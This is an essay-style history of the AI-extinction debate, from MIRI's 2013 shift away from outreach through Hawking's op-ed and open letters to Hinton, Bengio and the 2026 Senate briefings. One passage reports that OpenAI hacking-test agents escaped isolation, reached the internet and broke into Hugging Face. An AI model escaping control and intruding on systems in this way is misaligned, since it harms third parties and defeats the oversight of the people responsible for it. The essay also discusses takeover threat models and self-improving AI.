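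This is the best evidence for displacement in MIRI's documents, and it points to Rees rather than Hawking. Rees had co-founded CSER, and MIRI said openly that it could not compete with his kind of standing. But MIRI had provisionally decided to cut its outreach several months before that coverage, so CSER's success may have confirmed the decision rather than prompted it.

MIRI told its donors that it had chosen to do something else, but it may simply have failed to get attention. Some of its figures for 2013 do look like failure. About 65 people came to its relaunch party in April and about 75 to a September event for *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about the dangers of AI. Most were close friends of the institute. MIRI invited several major journalists to each event, but neither led to a major story. Muehlhauser recalled that its talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere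 drew between 15 and 50 people, and he thought most listeners didn't have enough background to follow the argument.

Still, those disappointments came after the decision and before the op-ed, so Hawking had nothing to do with them. MIRI's existing audience was growing. Its new website averaged 28,613 visitors a month, nearly double the old site's 14,843, and its newsletter grew from 9,152 subscribers to 10,024 during 2013.

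MIRI also had a positive reason to change. Muehlhauser wrote to supporters that spring, in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, that moving to research had been the goal "for roughly a decade" and that it was "a thrill" to have done it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of a result in mathematical logic within hours of MIRI posting it. Arguments about the future of AI had rarely drawn such a response from professors. Mathematicians could judge the result, and even work on it, without accepting any of MIRI's beliefs about superintelligence.

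### Yudkowsky's fiction

Yudkowsky kept looking for an audience. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky spent the institute's early years appealing directly to people interested in future technology, but their replies often had little to do with his argument. So he began writing for people who wanted to reason better, first in a long series of essays known as the Sequences and then in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel in which Harry grows up with a scientific education.

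When people first donated to MIRI, did research for it or helped in some other way, Muehlhauser liked to ask how they had first heard of it. By the end of 2013 the most common answer was the novel, followed by the Sequences. MIRI had given schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the novel's first seventeen chapters. This was also outreach, but it was meant to find a few people who might eventually work on the problem, and newspaper readers would have had no reason to notice it.

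Muehlhauser expected at least two exceptions to the cut in outreach in 2014. MIRI would publish *Smarter Than Us*, an ebook by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. It would probably also publish something about the film *Transcendence*, which offered a rare chance to draw many people to its writings. The article people read, however, was the four scientists' op-ed, which opened with the same film a few months later.

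### After the op-ed

MIRI published its next plan, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), on 11 June 2014, less than two months after The Huffington Post published the op-ed. In it, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI would continue to reduce its outreach and leave most of it to the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, FLI, Russell and others such as Barrat. He said his reasons "remain largely the same" as in April 2013, but that he was now more confident of them. He attributed the other institutes' success partly to their university affiliations and "impressive advisory boards", two of which included Hawking.

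He also reported that AI researchers had started to ask what the technical research agenda was and what they and their students could do, partly because of Russell's conversations with them at conferences. MIRI was writing such an agenda, and on this view the scientists were creating demand for it.

In its *2014 review* (2015), MIRI acknowledged that its own outreach had declined while public outreach about its main concerns had "massively increased", mostly because of other people, including Hawking and Musk. It called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve. MIRI had also grown from one full-time technical researcher to four. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014, slightly less than in 2013, when it had received one exceptional gift of about $525,000.

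None of these figures fits the idea that MIRI lost its supporters to Hawking. MIRI might still have returned to public campaigning in 2014 if nobody more eminent had been doing it. Muehlhauser's reasoning suggests this, since he was dividing the work according to who was best at each part. But he stayed out of campaigning because others were doing it well, and cheerfully told his donors so, which is different from being pushed out.

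### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015 FLI brought the two groups together at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Russell, Musk and the presidents of two major AI societies attended, as did Vernor Vinge and several people from MIRI. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its director that June, arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous. Instead, he wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), people quickly agreed that there was work to do.

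The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It called for more research into making AI systems reliable and useful, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." By 11 January, more than 70 people had signed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) introduced the letter that day and named Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser among the AI safety researchers who supported it. The number of signatories later passed 11,000.

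FLI chose whom to include in its list of prominent signatories, so the list is a useful test of whether the earlier spokespeople had been displaced. Russell heads it, and Hawking is followed immediately by Muehlhauser and then Yudkowsky, who is identified as a co-founder of MIRI. The list also includes Rees, three more MIRI researchers and Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University, along with Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel of AI researchers whose report did not mention Yudkowsky or his institute. The organisers do not appear to have been trying to hide the singularitarians.

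The signatories did not have to agree about much. The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it says the benefits of AI could include the end of disease and poverty. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni could therefore sign it and continue to dismiss fears of a machine takeover. Besides influencing who signed, MIRI had prepared a set of technical papers for the conference, and the research priorities document that accompanied the letter cites its work extensively.

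### MIRI's grant

Musk then gave $10 million for research, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used part of it to run a grant competition. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes the competition as the first peer-reviewed programme of its kind and puts the first round at $6.5 million for 37 researchers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that helped fund the awards, reports nearly 300 applicants, so roughly one in eight succeeded.

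MIRI received two of the grants, which together came to about $300,000, less than 5 per cent of the round. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician there, received $250,000 to study simplified models of the problems that a very powerful AI would pose. The proposal, *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, compared this research to the work of the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who described a multistage rocket on paper in 1903, long before anybody could build one. The other grant, about $50,000, was for AI Impacts, a forecasting project. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a new research centre.

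MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*, written that summer, says its grant was the fourth-largest project grant, a good result for an institute with no university behind it. It also reports that reviewers had more than once called a paper's results interesting but rejected it because they found the AI motivation "just too strange". MIRI had started to submit versions with most of the motivation removed. By 2015 publication had become easier, which MIRI attributed to progress in industry and new work on AI risk, including its own. If the scientists' prestige contributed to that change, it helped MIRI gain acceptance among academics.

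Russell and Selman became MIRI research advisers that summer. Bostrom, Tegmark and Tallinn were advisers already, so several of the people who might have displaced MIRI were advising it. In June, Russell and Soares appeared on the same panel at a Washington think tank (Future of Life Institute newsletter, 2015).

MIRI's income also kept growing. MIRI (2016) said the response to Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference had let it expand faster, and in 2015 it ran its most successful fundraiser up to that point. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, despite having "strong reservations" about its research and finding its impact hard to assess. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $14.7 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

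### Who minded the company

Some complaints about the new alliance came from MIRI's own side. When the op-ed appeared, one LessWrong reader was surprised that Russell had not mentioned MIRI in an interview, since his textbook discussed Yudkowsky. Another replied that this was unsurprising, because MIRI had no standing among mainstream academics and would not gain any soon. That was a fair description in April 2014, but the prediction was too gloomy, since Russell became a MIRI adviser fifteen months later.

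Others worried about embarrassing the scientists. In a LessWrong discussion of the open letter, *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, a commenter asked whether the forum's members should sign in large numbers or would look like "a giant LW puppy jumping up and down while barking loudly" just as serious people were taking an interest. Someone replied that so many strangers had signed that nobody would notice the forum's members. Some of Yudkowsky's readers evidently thought their support could hurt the cause and considered keeping quiet, although nobody had asked them to.

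A critic of MIRI who debated Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex made the clearest complaint about borrowed prestige. He dismissed the endorsements by Hawking and Musk as "more advertising" and asked how many of these admirers had published anything in computer science or pure mathematics. Maxwell Fritz, a trader who had read MIRI's appeals for money, made the point in a friendlier way in 2015. He told MIRI that it quoted famous people who thought AI was a real concern but did not show that those people believed in MIRI. He also wondered why MIRI was short of money if so many very rich people agreed with it.

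As Fritz had noticed, a warning from a scientist like Hawking gives listeners some reason to think that AI is dangerous, but no reason to think that a particular institute in Berkeley is working on the problem in the right way. MIRI replied that academics would need a year or two to evaluate its research. The op-ed had at least mentioned the institute by name, and MIRI quoted that sentence to its donors.

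MIRI cited Russell in much the same way. Muehlhauser, by then a member of a World Economic Forum council on AI, explained the danger in an article for the Forum by quoting Russell, whom he introduced as co-author of the world's leading AI textbook. He then quoted his colleague Yudkowsky making nearly the same argument, that the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else." A later fundraising appeal, *MIRI update and fundraising case*, recommended a talk by Russell as an excellent introduction to the subject.

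Soares did claim some credit, writing in July 2015 that a good part of the momentum could "plausibly be traced back, by one path or another," to early summits and blogs. That was true of Tallinn, who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, and of some of Russell's reading. But Soares was writing just before a fundraising drive, which gave him reason both to claim credit and to avoid sounding resentful. MIRI's good humour in these documents is therefore weak evidence of how everybody there felt.

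Among singularitarians, the optimists disliked Hawking's op-ed most. One of them, a writer calling himself Singularity Utopia, invented the term "Hawking Fallacy" for any fearful reaction to human-level AI. He expected such a machine to be almost certainly benevolent and to bring abundance. He objected to the op-ed because he thought Hawking was wrong, not because Hawking had taken anyone's place. Cameron (2014) answered him in *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*.

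### Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in public

Kurzweil was the most famous of the earlier spokespeople, and there is little sign that he became less so. He joined Google in December 2012, the month his university bought the Summit. Two years later, after Hawking's BBC interview, *Time* magazine published his reply to Hawking and Musk, which suggests that he was still a prominent voice on AI. He argued that people could manage the dangers of AI as they had managed those of biotechnology, and pointed to the Asilomar guidelines of 1975.

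Kurzweil was missing from the list of prominent signatories in January 2015. A LessWrong reader guessed that he wanted AI as soon as possible and thought it worth the risk. Jacobstein did sign, which shows that Singularity University itself was welcome. By early 2014 the university had not scheduled another Summit. But hopeful predictions still had an audience in March 2019, when the university bought the technology news site Futurism, which it said had 10 million readers (Singularity University, 2019).

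Yudkowsky had never been as famous as Kurzweil. He kept a devoted audience, mainly people who already cared about his subjects, while most of the public learned about the danger from others. He replied to the 2015 annual question on the website Edge, which was about machines that think, as did Russell, Tegmark and Bostrom. In February 2018 the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris interviewed Yudkowsky on his podcast. Harris told him that he had been "a much requested guest over the years" with "quite the cult following", then addressed listeners who did not know his work. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI* (2018) is a transcript of the conversation.

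One podcast is a limited record of seven years. A yearly count of the articles that quoted him from 2010 to 2022 would be far better evidence, especially compared with the same count for Russell. If his count fell sharply in 2014 and Russell's rose, the case for displacement would be stronger than it looks from MIRI's own papers.

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He posted it on LessWrong, where he could assume that readers knew the argument. The next year he began addressing the general public, and MIRI followed. It had given up outreach in 2013 to focus on research, but *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* ranked policy and communications above that research.

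## New scientific voices and the return of Yudkowsky, 2023 to 2026

Hawking had died in 2018, and Rees worried more about engineered diseases than about machines taking over. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Russell was the only one of the three whose main concern was still AI. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined him in warning about its risks. Both had spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers instead of following rules a programmer wrote. ChatGPT is a neural network, so both had helped develop the technology they were warning about.

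Hinton left his job at Google in the spring of 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI, as CBS News reported at the time in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. At 75, he was risking less than a mid-career researcher would have. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. The prize gave him the kind of title that had got Hawking into the headlines, and he had earned it in the field he was warning about.

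Brooks had complained in 2017 that Hawking and Rees did not work in AI. Critics could not use this objection, their easiest, against Hinton or against Bengio, whom CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* calls the most cited scientist alive. But knowing how a network learns does not tell anyone what a superintelligence would do, and Yann LeCun still rejects the whole idea.

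Bengio's argument is close to Russell's. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he applied it to agents, systems that act in the world to reach a goal. He told an interviewer that companies were making these systems ever more powerful without "the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake" (Sharma, 2026, *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*). Asked whether AI was already a weapon of mass destruction, he said that it was not now, but that it could become one.

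### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose founders had organised the 2014 op-ed, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

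Bengio and Russell signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and Bengio's institute announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila, 2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) also named the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* lists Bengio, with his Turing prize, and Russell, with his textbook, ahead of Musk and his companies. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories did not pause.

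Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote on the same page that people found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, and that a list of names would create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

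If 300 researchers are worried and each expects the others to laugh, all 300 keep quiet. That reason for silence disappears once their names are on one list and everybody knows that everybody else has read it, because their private agreement has become common knowledge. In 2014, Tegmark had given the same explanation for his colleagues' silence.

Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig and Kurzweil also signed, as did Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. The Center for AI Safety divided the signatories into "AI Scientists", including Russell, and "Other Notable Figures". It put Martin Rees in the second group with Bill Gates and Altman, although Rees had co-founded a research centre on existential risk eleven years earlier.

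The organisers changed the order of the signatories for reporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists the heads of the three companies first, then those who wrote the standard textbooks, then the Turing Award winners. The press followed that emphasis. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories and opened with the people who were building the technology. The Decoder noted that LeCun and the rest of Meta were missing.

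The 2014 op-ed at least sketched Good's argument. The statement gives no argument, mechanism, probability or policy. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. That is why so many people could agree to it, but it also means readers can judge it only by who signed.

Politicians responded well to the statement. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it and promised that his government was looking at the matter carefully. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) record in a critical review of the literature on AI and extinction. Six years earlier, the Parliament had removed a much milder sentence about the survival of the species from its resolution on robots.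 Von der Leyen was speaking for the Commission, so her speech doesn't show that the Parliament had changed its position, but the idea had plainly become easier to raise there. In October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the working groups drafting the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a kind of official role that Hawking never had.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI went further again with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Five Nobel laureates signed, including Hinton, as did Bengio, Wozniak, Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and an adviser to the Pope.

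The first condition gives scientists something close to a veto. As long as Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether there is any danger, a broad consensus on how to avoid it is a long way off, so the ban would probably last many years. This is closer to what Bill Joy wanted in 2000 than to anything the op-ed proposed. The second condition explains why the duke and duchess were involved, since they have no special knowledge of AI but can reach people who have never heard of Bengio.

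### Washington in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders became the scientists' most persistent host in Congress. In April 2026 he brought Tegmark and three other researchers together for a public discussion at the Capitol, two of them speaking from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that he cited the 2023 statement and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat since. All four panellists thought Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity did not overstate the danger. Tegmark thought the risk of civilisation collapsing was probably a lot higher. These are different outcomes, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate the probability of either.

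The subject became urgent in the summer. In July some of the roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a viral post that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, first reported that Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers at the private briefing as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

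Hinton attended the closed session at the Capitol on 16 September, as Fourlis (2026) confirmed in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, and talked to reporters on the way out. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He said that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people did something. He added that predictions of superintelligence used to be thirty or fifty years off, then ten or twenty, and that many researchers now said only a few years. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) took these remarks from NBC News and presented the year as a deadline for safeguards. Within a day or so, Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* had made the much stronger claim that a year was the time humans had left to control AI.

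Neri and Cozman had found no accident behind the fear of AI up to 2018. By 2026 there had been one, the Hugging Face attack, which Hinton called a "little Chernobyl".

None of this produced a law that month. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to twenty years. Congressmen Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. Donald Trump called the alarm a "HOAX". Reporters still sought opposing views. For CBS News' *AI risks*, broadcast on 27 September, David Pogue interviewed Hinton and two other people worried about the technology. He then asked Andrew Ng, who eleven years earlier had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars, whether anyone should take the warnings seriously.

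### Horvitz signs a paper on the intelligence explosion

The most detailed statement of the scientists' case, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), came out the same month. It has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. They think AI systems will do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

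Eric Horvitz is a co-author. In 2009 his sceptical panel had pointed to the field's slow progress. His signature on a paper that calls an intelligence explosion possible means that this reason no longer holds, though he may still think an explosion unlikely.

Chan and colleagues treat AI systems that can do research as a workforce that enlarges itself. They weigh its growth against the increasing difficulty of new discoveries with a quantity called the returns to research effort, written r. Suppose that each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before:

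- If each improvement doubles the AI workforce, the next one takes exactly as long (r = 1).
- If each triples it, the next one takes two-thirds of the time, and the one after that less than half (r is about 1.6).
- If each enlarges it by only half, the next one takes a third longer, and progress fades (r is about 0.6).

Estimates from the history of three branches of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

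Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues write that if these tests have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence on computing power mixed. They also say that AI has not yet raised researchers' productivity enough to start one, but they think the newest systems are getting close. Some of their evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI was writing more than 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026. Their first request to governments is therefore to make the companies report such figures in a standard form, so that outsiders can check them.

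By the autumn, recursive self-improvement had drawn interest from investors as well as professors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an article from November, lists four companies working on AI that improves itself, including one called Recursive. Bengio gave his CBS interview that month. He has regrets about his part in the technology and now runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI.

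### Yudkowsky goes back to the public

On 29 March 2023, the day newspapers reported the pause letter, *TIME* published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anybody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like the conditions of 2023. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

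In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues had argued, against Joy, that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce. His call for air strikes in effect answers that objection. It was also what most critics remembered, and Hawking's co-authors, who edited their text over several rounds, would probably have cut it.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its numbers until its behaviour looks right, and nobody writes down its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers therefore can't choose the goals a system will have once it is far cleverer than they are, and that if those goals are even slightly wrong, people will die as a side effect. The only remedy they propose is that nobody build such a system.

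Tegmark, who had organised the op-ed eleven years earlier, recommended the book, as did Ben Bernanke, the economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The actor and writer Stephen Fry called it the most important book he had read for years. Neither Bernanke nor Fry has any expertise in AI, so this time Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist, was borrowing prestige from people much better known than he was.

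### An afternoon in Westminster

These voices mixed, for example, at a hearing that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held on 17 December 2025 (transcribed in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). The chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, opened by reading out Hawking's 2014 remarks to the BBC about a machine that redesigns itself. He left out the famous sentence about the end of the human race and said that the committee wondered about the implications "for the human race".

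Then he introduced the two witnesses. Roman Yampolskiy was a tenured associate professor of computer science at the University of Louisville, the author of several books and more than 300 scholarly works, and "an alumnus of Singularity University". MIRI had dropped "Singularity" from its own name in 2013, partly to avoid confusion with that university. Twelve years later, the committee chair listed the university among Yampolskiy's distinctions. The other witness, Ethan Mollick, studies AI and work at the Wharton business school in Pennsylvania.

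Yampolskiy relied on prediction market estimates that human-level AI would arrive between 2027 and 2030. He expected superintelligence soon afterwards and wanted a ban. He compared the gap between superintelligence and the cleverest humans to the gap between humans and squirrels. Mollick was more cautious and gave the committee a good reason to distrust forecasts. In 2022 a group of the world's best forecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and people in the field had put it at 8 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025.

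Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, then held up a book that somebody had sent him unasked. It was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Swayne called "someone I have never heard of", but he read aloud the praise on the back from "one of our great characters and sages, Stephen Fry". He asked the witnesses how worried they were about superintelligence, on a scale of one to ten.

"Eleven," said Yampolskiy. "It is a good book. You should read it." Swayne had read only the introduction and promised to finish the book over the weekend. When he asked about stocking a bunker, Yampolskiy said bunkers would not help.

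Mollick rated his concern at four or five. He doubted that anyone would build superintelligence, but he said that many people who study the field are very concerned, and told the committee not to let his five discourage it from "listening to the 11s". Part of his worry came from knowing that these experts were worried, so averaging his five with an 11, as Yampolskiy did to get eight, would count the same opinion twice.

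Yudkowsky had worked on the subject for a quarter of a century and had a book from a major publisher, but an MP on a committee studying it still did not know who he was, though Hawking needed no introduction seven years after his death. This is more consistent with the movement having always been obscure outside its own circle than with Hawking having pushed it out of view. However, this is only one MP, and his colleagues may have been better informed.

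### Company heads as witnesses

Mollick also told the committee that he thought the AI companies wanted to grow and make money, and that some of them wanted to build a superintelligent machine "that will either save or doom us all". The people who run those companies have become authorities on the danger they are creating. In September 2026, Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He wanted the industry to slow down and thought a kill switch might be a good idea, but he opposed banning superintelligence because he thought the world would lose medical cures and authoritarian countries would build it anyway.

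Russell now cites the AI companies' own leaders. He told NDTV in November 2026 that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had all said superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and that they put the chance at "10 to 20, 30, even 50 per cent". He said Meta had held out for a while, but its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had since asked why anybody would expect humans to stay in control. Wang's question was about control, and the interview includes no estimate from him of the chance of extinction.

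In 2016 Russell and Dafoe objected that Etzioni's survey counted opinions without addressing the argument, but ten years later Russell was counting opinions himself. He still has his argument about objectives, and he gave NDTV a second one, that people who hand more and more of their thinking to machines will lose the ability to take it back. A television audience, though, can grasp "even the bosses say so" in a few seconds, while his usual question, "how do you retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings?", takes longer to think through.

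The bosses' estimates are not independent evidence either. Musk, who founded xAI, reportedly became alarmed after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's argument overlaps heavily with Yudkowsky's and Russell's, so when Russell cites Musk, he is partly citing arguments he already makes himself.

He also speculated that machines might kill everyone in about 72 hours by blocking the Sun's light until the Earth became a frozen ball of nitrogen and oxygen. The oceans and the ground hold far too much heat for the air to freeze in three days. His argument doesn't depend on this scenario, but he was a computer scientist talking about planetary physics, and a physicist like Hawking would have caught the error.

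### Whose interest a warning serves

People usually believe a statement more readily when it goes against the speaker's interests. A cigarette manufacturer who says that smoking kills is more convincing than a doctor's leaflet, because he loses customers by saying it. Amodei's warnings are more convincing for this reason only if they go against his own interests.

Suppose that 40 of 100 company heads privately think AI is very dangerous and 60 do not. If warnings drive customers away, perhaps 20 of the worried heads and only 3 of the others will issue them, so 20 of the 23 warnings will be sincere. If warnings attract investors by making a product sound powerful, perhaps 30 from each group will issue them, and only half will be sincere. In either case, the sincere warnings could all be wrong.

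Critics think the second case is closer to the truth. Bareis and colleagues accuse Musk, Altman and others of "strategic opportunism", saying that alarming claims about what AI can do bring them attention, political power and venture capital. They say that the acclaimed scientists who sign the same letters lend these claims "considerable legitimacy". They recommend that regulators focus on how companies are using AI now and who owns it, rather than on the worst imaginable outcome.

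Their suspicion is reasonable, but they apply it too widely. Their list of people who spread alarm includes the investor Marc Andreessen, who published a long essay in 2023 ridiculing the fear that AI would kill everyone. Their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers can show that the arguments are speculative, but not why Altman makes them. The charge also fits some scientists poorly. Hinton left his company before he spoke out. Bengio's non-profit does depend on public concern, but with his record he could earn far more in industry.

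In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examine 31 texts about AI by influential scientists, executives, investors and journalists, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts wrote 13 of the texts and pessimists 10. Both camps tended to describe AI as something that acts by itself, which hides the people who develop and manage it. The sample was chosen by hand, so it cannot show how common this habit is, but other examples are easy to find. Sanders, for instance, quotes developers as saying "we are losing control of the technology we developed". This makes the loss of control sound like something that happens to them, though their companies decide how large a system to train next.

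In CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*, Sanders told his colleagues to listen to "the people who know the most", the ones who built the technology. He also said in the interview that the companies' chiefs had pushed ahead for years to make as much money as they could, and that they could not regulate themselves. These views are consistent, because an engineer may understand a technology's dangers better than anybody and still be the wrong person to decide whether the company should keep developing it.

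## Which arguments reached the public, and which did not

By 2026, most television viewers had probably already heard that AI might wipe out humanity, so Russell could make his point by citing how many company heads were worried. Fewer viewers would have heard the reasons, most of which the singularitarians had worked out before 2014, because the famous scientists passed on only some of them.

### The institute's plan in 2004

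The Singularity Institute's people did not at first warn against superintelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the technologies and work needed to create a mind cleverer than people. Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". He thought nanotechnology was more likely than AI to destroy humanity.

The goal had not changed four years later. In April 2004 a blogger, Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied a passage from the institute's website that described an intelligence explosion as an effect that "snowballs". The institute called itself a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

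Its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, followed in May. In it, Emerson (2004) announced a project to write the world's first artificial general intelligence and appealed for singularitarians who could program. The team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and the institute was trying to raise $10,000 towards a subsistence salary for him. The institute is now known for wanting nobody to build superintelligence.

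Emerson's bulletin also explained why the institute chose AI over other routes, such as connecting brains to computers. It argued that a small organisation could do more to advance AI, which would probably arrive first anyway, so "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence". But the institute would not begin any project that might endanger humanity until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had already described the design features that would make a machine benevolent, and by 2004 Yudkowsky was working on a formal theory. The bulletin did not explain why an intelligent machine might not be benevolent.

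The rewards Emerson described were large but less exotic than the institute's reputation would suggest. He wrote that greater intelligence would make it much easier to prevent and treat Alzheimer's disease and AIDS, and would help with every other humanitarian problem. He did not promise immortality, though the institute was sponsoring a conference where one of the speakers campaigned against ageing. The bulletin describes uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer, as one possible route to a superhuman mind. *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists an introductory article on uploading among the institute's new pages.

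### The full argument, 2008 and 2012

Yudkowsky says on his website that everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier is "completely obsolete". His chapter in the 2008 Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* is much more pessimistic than that early work, and it contains nearly every argument later made about AI and extinction.

Yudkowsky started by explaining that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because all humans have much the same brain. This fails for machines, but people do it anyway, often without noticing. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp that could observe every part of the Earth at once. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to treat Uncomp as if it were in one place doing one thing at a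 time.

He then argued that a machine could have almost any goals, however intelligent it was. Any two AI designs, he wrote, might be less similar to each other "than you are to a petunia". His example was the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect would prefer other giant insects. The artist might reply that an advanced alien could re-engineer itself to like soft skin, but even if it could, an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to. People make the same mistake when they assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will adopt human values.

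Nobody can say what AIs in general will want, just as nobody can say whether bridges in general will carry 30 tons, though an engineer can design a particular bridge that will. Yudkowsky applied this point to both optimists and pessimists, and called their shared error the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but to conclude that the future will be full of them, you also have to show that it would want to build them.

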